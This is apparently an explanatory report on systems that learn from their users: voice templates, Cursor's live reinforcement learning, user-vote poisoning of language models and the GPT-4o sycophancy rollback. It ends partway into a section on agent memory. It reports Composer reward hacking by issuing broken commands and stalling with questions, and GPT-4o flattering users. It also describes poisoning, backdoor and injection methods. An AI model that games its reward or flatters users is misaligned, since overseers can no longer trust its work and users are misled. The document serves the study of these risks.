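If an impostor has a 1% chance of success on each call, the chance of at least one success in 20 calls is 18%. If a corrupted model raises the chance per call to 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 calls is 88%.

That comparison is between a healthy model and a corrupted one, but a bank must choose between fixed and adaptive models before it knows which will become corrupted. Suppose that adaptation lowers p from 1% to 0.6% for healthy models, and that accepting an impostor once permanently raises it to 10%. The table shows the expected results if 1,000 impostors each target a different customer.

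| Calls by each impostor | Customers affected, fixed models | Customers affected, adaptive models | Impostor calls accepted, fixed models | Impostor calls accepted, adaptive models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 58 | 100 | 85 |
| 20 | 182 | 113 | 200 | 223 |
| 40 | 331 | 214 | 400 | 648 |

With ten calls each, adaptation reduces both the number of customers affected and the number of impostor calls accepted. With 20, fewer customers are affected, but the system accepts more impostor calls because the successful impostors keep getting in. With 40, adaptation still protects about a third of the customers who would otherwise have been affected, but the others suffer many more intrusions.

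The bank's average false acceptance rate depends on where impostors call. If a share c of their calls goes to accounts with corrupted models, the average is

0.6% × (1 − c) + 10% × c

This exceeds the 1% rate of fixed models once c is above about 4.3%. If impostors chose accounts at random, one account in 23 would have to be corrupted before the average got worse, which is hard to imagine at a bank. But impostors have reason to return to an account that has let them in, so far fewer corrupted accounts could receive that share of their calls.

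The assumed figures favour adaptation because a lower EER reduces false acceptances only if the operator adjusts the threshold as scores drift. They may also exaggerate its danger, since one accepted recording might raise an impostor's chances by much less than a factor of ten, and genuine calls would gradually dilute its effect.

### How cloned voices change the argument

The main experiments on adaptive speaker models used ordinary people as impostors, speaking in their own voices, but an attacker can now use software to imitate a particular customer. In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a free service to clone his voice from five minutes of speech, then got into his own Lloyds Bank account with the clone, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. Senapati's *From Voice to Device Biometrics* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,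 as saying in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" authentication by voiceprint.

Cox's test, Altman's remark and fraud statistics don't show how often cloned speech gets past a bank's current system. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that voice fraud in banking rose by about 30% in 2025, after synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions increased roughly twentyfold in 2024. But voice fraud includes calls that deceive people rather than a bank's automatic voice check, such as one in which a cloned voice impersonated a company's chief financial officer.

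A low false acceptance rate also doesn't show that a system can resist a prepared attack, because the ordinary rate covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who simply present their own voice, face or fingerprint. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in, added a section on adapting stored templates to its testing requirements in 2017. Later that month, it replaced the term "active impostor attempt" with "zero-effort impostor attempt", according to the revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

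In *Theoretical Vulnerabilities in MAP Speaker Adaptation*, Ohki and Otsuka (2017) found that artificial inputs matched about 99% of customers within two attempts, even though the speaker verification software had an equal error rate (EER) of about 1%. They fed these inputs directly into the matching software, so the result doesn't carry over to telephone calls or cloned speech. They also used "adaptation" to mean building a customer's model from a general one at enrolment, and their models didn't update after use.

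Voice cloning weakens the case for adaptation because a system that makes fewer errors against ordinary impostors may be little better at rejecting clones. Strict update thresholds and confidence weights may not help much either, since a good clone can score as high as the real customer.

Voice cloning also weakens part of the case against adaptation. If a clone has a 50% chance of being accepted on each call, an attacker has a 97% chance of at least one success in five calls to a fixed model, and so hardly needs the model to change. A clone that closely resembles the customer's voice would also shift her model less than an ordinary impostor's voice would.

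The remaining danger is that the model retains features of the cloned speech. If voice-cloning software leaves a characteristic trace in its output, the model might learn it and give higher scores to later clones from the same software. An attacker might also blend the customer's voice with their own and gradually increase the proportion of their own voice, as the Oxford researchers did with faces. The attacker could then get in using their natural voice, even after the bank had installed a detector for synthetic speech.

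Adaptation could conceivably improve security in one case, when an attacker clones a customer's voice from old recordings. The clone may match a voiceprint from the same period better than the customer herself does now. A voiceprint updated as her voice changed would match the old recordings less well.

No published study appears to have tested self-updating speaker models against cloned speech used in an attack. *SVeritas* (2025), a set of tests for speaker verification, covers cloned and converted speech, age differences and enrolment with several recordings, but its listed conditions don't include models that update between attempts. Zhang and colleagues combined updating with synthetic voices, but those voices represented two legitimate users of a shared assistant, not an attacker copying one of them.

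A direct test would present the same voice clones to fixed and adaptive versions of each model. It would then measure how often the models accepted the customer, new clones and the attacker's natural voice. The last two measurements are needed to detect the lasting harm that critics fear.

### Who still uses voice verification

Large technology companies have been leaving the voice biometrics market. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Voice ID in May 2025, a year before the service's planned closure (Biometric Update, *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*). Google removed references to its Speaker ID service from its website in July 2025 (Mitchell, 2025, *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*). Microsoft planned to retire its Azure Speaker Recognition service in September 2025, according to a moderator's reply to Karyna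 (2025) on the company's support forum.

Microsoft also owns Nuance, which had 80–90% of the market for voice verification in call centres when Microsoft bought it in 2022. Matt Smallman, a consultant, told Mitchell in August 2025 that Gatekeeper had officially been off sale since July 2024, although companies were still buying and using it. Mitchell reported that Microsoft had set no date for ending the product. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper* lists December 2025 as the end of support for hosted systems and June 2026 for systems on customers' own premises, but Resemble AI sells a competing product.

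These departures don't settle whether adaptation, or even voice verification itself, is secure. Smallman said Amazon and Google left mainly because their products never suited large banks, and that the growing difficulty of detecting synthetic speech added a risk to their reputations. Pindrop, Daon, Veridas and others still sell the technology. Smallman also considers cloned voices more dangerous when criminals use them to trick customers into revealing passwords or authorising payments than when they use them to fool verification systems.

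Many banks have kept voice verification. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* lets customers in when they say "My voice is my password", and callers whose voices don't match get security questions. Chase (*Security as unique as your voice*) and Fidelity also offer voice checks. USAA's *Voice ID FAQ* describes its voice check as a new feature that reduces the need for passwords and one-time codes.

Some organisations still make claims that Cox's experiment contradicts or makes irrelevant. Ulster Bank's *Voice ID* tells customers that "nobody can copy your voiceprint". That may be true of the stored file, but an attacker needs only recordings of the customer's speech. In the first direct case, the ombudsman wrote that Voice ID can't be "guessed or imitated like a password or PIN".

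Other banks combine voice with a second check. Santander requires customers using Voice ID to call from the number it has on file, according to its *Telephone Banking*. Charles Schwab says in *Schwab voice ID Service* that higher-risk transactions may still require a PIN. According to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, bankers are working on combining voice with a PIN or security question, along with detection of synthetic speech.

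### When each side is right

The case for adaptation is strongest when the system checks a second factor, such as a PIN, before updating the voice model. A bank could let most callers in by voice alone and update the model only after calls in which the customer had to enter a PIN for another reason, such as a large transfer. It could also update the model after a failed voice match, once the caller has passed another check. Banner Bank's *Voice Verification* says that the bank asks questions after a failed match and that the system "will continue to learn your voice", but it doesn't say whether the caller must answer correctly first.

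The second factor must be hard for the same attacker to obtain. Someone who has collected recordings of a customer may also know her date of birth and mother's maiden name. A relative may know her PIN. A code sent to a registered phone is better evidence, unless the attacker has the phone or persuades the customer to read the code aloud.

The first voiceprint needs the same care. Before enrolling a customer, Ulster Bank asks for a customer number, PIN and password and sends a one-time passcode. Chase creates the voiceprint during an ordinary service call, so its reliability depends on how well the bank has identified that caller.

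When the bank uses no second factor, adaptation is easiest to justify for customers who gave plenty of speech at enrolment and call often, as long as the bank limits failed attempts and corrects for drifting scores. These customers' models start out accurate, and frequent genuine calls dilute the effect of a mistaken update. Storing recordings separately, as Shum and colleagues did, would also make a mistake easier to undo. Slower updates would reduce the damage from each mistake but make the system less adaptable, as Biggio and colleagues described for face recognition.

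The critics are right about accounts with a short enrolment, few genuine calls and no check beyond the voice, where one wrong recording does the most harm. For these accounts, re-enrolling the caller after confirming their identity is safer than updating the voiceprint automatically. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) offers this to callers whose voices have changed. An operator can delete the old voiceprint and help the caller enrol a new one, according to the ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026).

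## Cursor: a coding assistant retrained on the suggestions users accept

A self-updating voice model learns from the callers it accepts, but in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, the programmer decides whether to accept the changes a model suggests. In September 2025 the company, also called Cursor, announced that it was retraining the model on these decisions many times a day. Each round changes the model's weights, so one programmer's choices can affect the suggestions others see.

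### Learning when to suggest an edit

The model, called Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. It may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Bad suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code gives too little information for any model to guess what comes next. Cursor therefore wanted Tab to show a suggestion only when it had a reasonable chance of being right.

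Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe two ways to do this in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter that scored each suggestion based on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed Tab itself through reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more or less likely according to a numerical reward.

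In the engineers' simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gives an average reward of 0.15, and showing one with a 10% chance gives -0.15. The average is positive only if the chance is above 25%. Cursor could set a different cut-off by changing the two rewards. Its actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

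After collecting the users' decisions, the training software adjusts the weights by a rule known as the policy gradient:

change in weights ∝ average of (reward × ∇ log π(suggestion | code))

Here π(suggestion | code) is the probability that the model produces this suggestion for this code, and ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

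The rule is exact only if the suggestions come from the model being updated. After one update the model behaves slightly differently, and the old decisions are responses to the previous version. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can make the next update. In 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). If users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, they would have accepted 300 of every 1,000 and rejected 700. The new model would have made 790 suggestions instead, of which users would have accepted about 303 and rejected 487. Programmers got roughly as many useful suggestions with far fewer interruptions, although acceptance doesn't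 show whether the code was good.

### Training an agent on its users' reactions

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that can read and edit files, search a codebase and run commands. Developers usually train such agents on simulated tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and that training on real sessions avoids the need to simulate that person.

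Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from sessions with the current version. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if no result is significantly worse than before. The cycle takes about five hours. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions to improve the model.

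Part of the reward comes from the agent's edits, though the engineers don't list every signal in it. They measured the benefit in an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. With live training, edits by Composer 1.5 were 2.28% more likely to remain in the codebase, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but they come from real work, where improvements on a benchmark often fail to appear.

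### Broken commands and needless questions

Composer also learned to exploit its reward, without any help from an attacker. Researchers call this reward hacking. In the first case, Cursor had been discarding every example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

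Suppose, for illustration, that success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken command earns 0, so the agent does better by issuing the broken command. Cursor corrected the mistake by counting broken commands as negative examples. If they also earn −1, the honest attempt becomes the better choice.

The second case was harder to spot. Composer started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward would eventually have discouraged further questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

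In both cases, doing nothing useful scored better than trying and failing. Tab's reward is intentionally designed the same way, because showing no suggestion does no harm. But a programmer who has asked an agent for a working feature gets little from a broken command.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users complain about cheating, while in a simulation the agent just gets a higher score. This argument is reasonable when complaints affect the reward. Complaints about the broken commands didn't, because Cursor had thrown out the examples that users were likely to complain about. Users also won't complain about a security flaw they haven't noticed. When Cursor described the method, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a flaw can take months to cause trouble.

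Simulated training has similar problems. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the agent putting long stretches of reasoning into code comments, or ceasing to use any tool except the terminal, while the company was training the next model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later exercise in which Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. In live training, however, the faulty behaviour can reach customers before anyone corrects it.

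### How common live training is

Cursor may no longer train its agents this way. The technical report on Composer 2 describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, and the announcement of Composer 2.5 in May 2026 describes 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Neither mentions updates from live use. Cursor could have added them after release, as it did with Composer 1.5, so the practice may have continued.

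SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). By early November, the menu of models on Cursor's home page listed Grok but no longer Composer. At the end of that month the product became Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

User data still go into the newer models, but apparently more slowly. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, says that training used trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. Neither describes a model that changes every few hours. Fast updates are also poorly suited to long tasks, because an agent that works alone for half a day gets little feedback in a five-hour cycle. Cursor's engineers anticipated this problem in March and said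 they were adapting the method to rarer but clearer feedback.

Other companies seem to use users' reactions less directly in training. In 2025 the Tab engineers said their approach was unusual because most providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months. GitHub trains Copilot's edit suggestions on editing sessions recorded by volunteers inside the company, then refines the model with rewards from a second AI model that grades each suggestion. It uses users' acceptances only at the end, to compare finished candidates in A/B tests. GitHub tried nearly thirty candidates in the summer of 2025 and released none, because none was good enough to replace the existing model.

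The version GitHub released that November showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. These results are close to Cursor's with Tab, although the two companies started from different models. They suggest that a company can train a model to make fewer suggestions without updating its weights from live use. GitHub is also exploring suggestions that adjust to each developer's habits, which would be closer to a personal voice template.

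Cognition, the company behind the editor Windsurf, says it uses feedback from production to guide its training runs. In its example, engineers noticed that their agent lacked tools for finding definitions in code, built those tools and retrained the model. People decided what to change, and users' reactions did not update the weights directly.

### What a hostile user could influence

The policy gradient used to train Cursor's model only makes the model's own outputs more or less likely, so a hostile user can't insert a suggestion directly, as an impostor can add speech to a voice template. The user has to wait for a harmful suggestion, or write code that prompts one, and then accept it. Users control the surrounding code and their response to each suggestion, but not the reward formula.

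In the simplified Tab example, one acceptance cancels out three rejections. Suppose honest users accept a certain kind of bad suggestion with probability p, and hostile users, who always accept it, account for a share s of the times it appears. The overall acceptance rate is s + (1 − s)p, which exceeds 25% when

s > (0.25 − p) / (1 − p)

| Honest users accept | Hostile share needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
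| 5% | 21% |
| 15% | 12% |
| 20% | 6% |

Reaching these shares for a suggestion that appears everywhere would take an enormous number of accounts, but far fewer could be enough for rare code. If a suggestion for an obscure library appears to honest users 300 times in a cycle and they accept it 15 times, 80 hostile acceptances would raise the overall rate to 25%. Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in a cycle, so those 80 would be a tiny fraction of the total. A low average rate of hostile acceptances therefore doesn't protect a rare suggestion, just as a low average rate of impostor calls doesn't protect a bank customer whom one impostor targets.

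The calculation shows when the reward begins to favour the bad suggestion, but not how quickly the model would change. Eighty examples in a huge batch barely change the weights, and what the model learns from similar code elsewhere may counteract them. A hostile group would probably have to keep going for many cycles.

An attacker might not need accounts at all. Security researchers have hijacked coding agents, including Cursor's, by hiding instructions in outside material that the agents read. Such an attack normally affects one session and doesn't change the model's weights. Under live training, however, that session could become training data, and if the user kept the agent's edits, they might be rewarded as a success. The feedback would then come from an honest user, so limiting how much each account can contribute wouldn't stop the attack.

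### What large batches and tests can stop

If users' reactions vary at random, a batch four times as large halves the error in the average. Larger batches also dilute a fixed number of hostile responses. For example, 100 of them make up 1% of a batch of 10,000 but 0.01% of a batch of a million. But averaging doesn't remove the bias from coordinated hostile responses if their share stays the same as the batch grows.

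This protection would weaken if Cursor tailored Composer to particular organisations, another idea from its March post. In a company with 50 programmers, one disgruntled employee would supply about 2% of the feedback, and perhaps most of the feedback on code that few colleagues touch. The damage would at least be limited to that company, as long as the tailored weights stayed there.

The tests before release can block a version that has become generally worse at programming. The main test, CursorBench, uses tasks from Cursor engineers' own working sessions. When Composer 2 came out, further tests covered ambiguous requests, instruction following, code quality, interruptions, and whether the agent leaves code alone when a user only asks a question. None of these specifically tested security. A version with a harmful behavior that appears only with one unusual library could easily pass them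 all.

Slow changes could also get past the tests. Cursor describes them as a check that a new version isn't worse than the previous one. If that is the only comparison, a loss of 0.2 points per release would look like noise each time but add up to 6 points after 30 releases, or about a week. Comparing each version with a much older one, as Russu proposed for face templates, would reveal the trend.

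A test also loses value if its answers leak into training. Cursor admits that Grok 4.5 had an advantage on CursorBench because an old copy of Cursor's code was accidentally included in the training data. That happened in a conventional training run, and retraining on live sessions every few hours creates many more chances for the same mistake.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on Cursor's live training or an independent study of its security. The closest research concerns other training setups. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists work going back to 2019 on attackers who tamper with the rewards a model learns from. *Bait* (2026) examines services that let customers supply both the training tasks and the reward, and shows that a customer can use such a service to produce a model that assists with illegal activities. Cursor's users have much less control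 over training, since the company defines the reward and mixes each person's reactions with everyone else's.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), which simulated coordinated feedback on a chatbot's answers, recommends looking for statistically improbable patterns, such as a sudden surge of approval for an obscure claim. A similar check could flag a burst of accepted suggestions involving one little-used library. Cursor's two accounts of live training describe monitoring the model's behaviour but don't mention checking who supplies the feedback.

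## User votes as training data: a poisoning experiment and the GPT-4o rollback

Cursor's users train its model by accepting or rejecting edits. Some chatbot developers similarly train their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user, who can only write prompts and vote, could plant false facts or insecure coding habits in the kind of language model behind chatbots.

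### How a vote changes the weights

Preference training adjusts a model's weights so that answers people liked become more probable and answers they disliked become less so. Some developers use reinforcement learning for this, as Cursor does. Hillel and colleagues mainly used a method called KTO, which learns directly from single answers marked good or bad. For each answer, the software compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

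shift = log p(answer | prompt, new model) − log p(answer | prompt, old model)

Training increases the shift for upvoted answers and decreases it for downvoted ones. If training raises the probability of an upvoted answer from 10% to 20%, the shift is log 2, or about 0.69. Votes have less effect once the shift is large, which keeps the model fairly close to the frozen copy.

An attacker first has to get the model to give a false answer. In the experiment, the attacker prompted the model with a false answer and a harmless one and had it choose between them at random. The attacker then upvoted the response if it was the false answer or downvoted it if it was the harmless one.

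The random choice matters because a vote teaches the model most when the answer could have gone either way. If the model never gives the false answer, the attacker has nothing to upvote. If the prompt makes the model give it every time, an upvote rewards what the model already does in that situation, and the weights barely move. The policy gradient rule that Cursor uses makes this easy to calculate. If the model picks the false answer with probability p, an upvote pushes the model towards it in proportion to 1 − p. The attacker gets to cast that upvote in a share p of attempts, so

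average push per attempt ∝ p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. KTO's formula differs, but the same reasoning applies. On the attacker's prompts, the two models tested were reasonably close to an even split, giving the false answer 47% and 68% of the time.

### What votes alone achieved

The two models were Zephyr-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B, which anyone can download. Each has about seven billion weights. Of the 2,000 examples in the standard training set, 200 were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback. The researchers used a program to assign the attacker's votes. After training, they questioned the model without the attacker's instructions, either asking it to choose between a true and a false statement or letting it answer freely.

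The researchers first measured an upper bound on the attack's effect by giving the attacker direct access to the training data, where the attacker could pair a plain question with a false answer and mark the answer as good. The trained model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave false answers to 93% of open ones, while its score on a test of general ability hardly changed. Ordinary users have no such access, so these figures measure how easily the training method can teach a model falsehoods, not what users could do to a chatbot.

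With votes alone, the effect was smaller and depended heavily on the kind of question.

| What the attacker promoted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | Almost no effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Almost no effect |
| Insecure code | Not given | 53% | 60% |

The higher figure for the invented animal comes from prompts that also contained the question the researchers asked later. Picking at random between two statements would give 50%, so the 51% result means the model no longer tended to reject the animal's existence but did not consistently accept it either.

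The models reverted to what they had learned before the attack when asked open questions about the animal or the news, even when 40% of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of the answers were false. People rarely ask chatbots to choose between two prepared statements, so the multiple-choice results make the attack on facts look more effective than it would be in ordinary use.

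The coding result is more worrying. With the standard 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's freely written solutions left out the check that a website's security certificate is valid, which exposes the connection to eavesdropping. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to promote because the model could already write it, so the votes only had to make it more likely, whereas the invented animal contradicted what the model had learned. The test used requests to sensitive services like the one in the poisoned examples, so 60% is not a rate for code in general.

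The training method made a large difference too. The researchers repeated the animal experiment with DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. They describe the effect as comparable to KTO's, but it was much weaker, at 11% on multiple choice relative to the untrained model and 5% of open answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found limited success with DPO on a different task, where an attack that poisoned 10% of the pairs worked 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. This may be because DPO trains the model to rank the poisoned answer above the other one, which it can learn to do without often producing the poisoned answer.

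### Could an attacker supply a tenth of the votes?

A popular chatbot collects far more than 2,000 votes. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that 372 users of a coding assistant at Google voted on about 0.6% of its answers during a nine-week study. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people were sending OpenAI's ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. If ChatGPT's users voted at the same rate as the Google programmers, they would cast about 15 million votes a day, and an attacker would have to add about 1.7 million a day to supply a tenth of the total. The public may vote much less often than programmers, but even at a tenth of the rate, the attacker would need about 170,000 votes a day.

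Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended more on the number of poisoned votes than on their share of the total, so it can be practical even when that share is small. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples about false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. One person could cast 100 votes in an afternoon. The researchers attribute the result to the poisoned votes all pushing the model in the same direction, while votes on other subjects neither help nor hinder them.

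However, only votes that reach the training set count. Suppose a provider collects 15 million votes and trains on a random 15,000 of them. An attacker who casts 100 votes will probably have none in the sample, and would have to cast about 100,000 to get 100 in. With random sampling, the attacker's share of all votes therefore matters again. Sampling protects less well if the provider favors unusual conversations or balances subjects so that rare ones are well represented.

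*Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that Anthropic keeps conversations with its chatbot Claude for longer if users have voted on them. An attacker may also be able to avoid a conspicuous burst by casting a few votes each day, if votes stay available for months. The same paper warns that voters are self-selected and may respond mostly to very good or very bad answers, so even honest votes are an uneven sample of users' opinions.

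### When the number matters more than the share

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack's efficiency as the relation between the amount of poisoned data and the attack's success, and its persistence as how well the effect survives later training. Earlier work usually expressed the amount as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that large models were safer, because they learn from more text and an attacker would have to poison more of it.

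To test how many poisoned documents an attack needs, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase chosen by the attacker. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, even though these made up just 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's.

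The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a finished model into an assistant. The trigger made the fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

A trigger phrase makes this easier, because ordinary text almost never contains it and so almost never teaches the model a different response. When a false statement is about a well-known fact, other text teaches the model the true version. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied this conflict during continued pretraining, in which a developer updates an existing model by training it on new text. They trained four models on true and false statements about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest.

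| False statements in the new text | Answers that matched the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | 55–64% |

Going by the training settings, the 10% condition still contained roughly 4,800 false examples, or about 90 for each fact. These changed few answers because the models saw nine times as many true examples. The total number of examples was the same in every condition, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of adding false statements from that of removing true ones. It does suggest that when honest data cover the same question, an attacker needs more false examples than there are true ones, or nearly as many.

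For user votes, this means there would probably be many honest votes on the same subject as a falsehood about a famous city, but there might be none for one about a small company. Insecure code is somewhere in between. Many people ask for code, but users who don't notice a missing security check may upvote the insecure code themselves because the program runs.

Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack that uses a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy instructed to answer in German. A user called Michael requested every list. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists requested by other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. The ordinary lists probably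 helped the model learn what distinguished the poisoned ones. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

A provider therefore can't prove that suspicious votes are harmless by training a test model on them alone. In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, though, the effect might help the defender. Their attacker wants the falsehood to appear in ordinary conversations, but all the poisoned votes come from conversations containing an odd instruction to choose at random. Enough ordinary data might teach the model to give the false answer only after that instruction. This might partly explain why the planted facts seldom appeared in open answers, though no experiment has tested it.

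Later training can also weaken an attack. Souly and colleagues found that a planted habit of switching from English to German faded slowly as they continued training on clean text, and that the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They didn't test whether their attacks would survive the full training that turns a model into a safe assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since shown that planted behaviour can survive such training, though it weakens sharply as the poisoned share of the data falls. Hillel and colleagues measured their models after a single round of training on votes, so it is unclear how long the insecure coding habit would last if training continued on honest votes.

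### How votes helped to make GPT-4o a flatterer

User votes can push a model in a bad direction without any attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

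OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

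An invented example shows how a change of weights could do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the rewards are

honest answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

With w at 0.2, the honest answer beats the flattering one by 0.74 to 0.66. With w at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer scores higher whenever w is above one third, even though the users' votes are all sincere and are the same in both cases.

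More votes wouldn't have solved the problem, because many voters shared the preference. Checks for fake accounts or bursts of coordinated votes would have found nothing wrong either.

OpenAI was cautious about how much of the model's change in behavior to blame on votes. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory and added fresher training data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the vote signal.

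### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The results of such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which were also used in training, so a model that had learned to win votes by flattery would tend to do well on both. A voice system has the same problem when it uses one match score to decide both whom to admit and what to learn.

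Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the problem quickly without retraining. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

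The rollback worked well because the fault was obvious and OpenAI caught it within days. Flattery showed up in conversations on every subject, so many users could notice it. A habit of writing insecure code for only one kind of service could go unnoticed through several updates. The company would then have to work out which version was the last one without the fault, and returning to it would mean discarding months of useful training.

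### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a release even when A/B tests look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

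For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These comparisons are with the version of GPT-4o in use at the time, so the improvement came on top of the April rollback. But if the tests scored answers in much the same way as the training did, they could miss the same kinds of flattery.

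OpenAI kept learning from its users after the GPT-4o rollback. GPT-5 launched with a router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower, more careful one should answer each question. OpenAI trained the router continuously on live signals, including which answers users preferred and when they switched models. It also used measured correctness, which doesn't depend on whether users were pleased.

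## AI agents that write their own memory

The notes an AI agent saves to its memory can affect its next session, whereas user votes affect a model only when a developer retrains it. A coding agent may note which testing tool a project uses, and an email assistant may note that a deadline has moved. But agents also read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and they can save false statements from these in their notes.

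### How a session becomes a memory

First, something has to trigger a note. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways this happens:

1. A piece of text directly instructs the agent to remember something.
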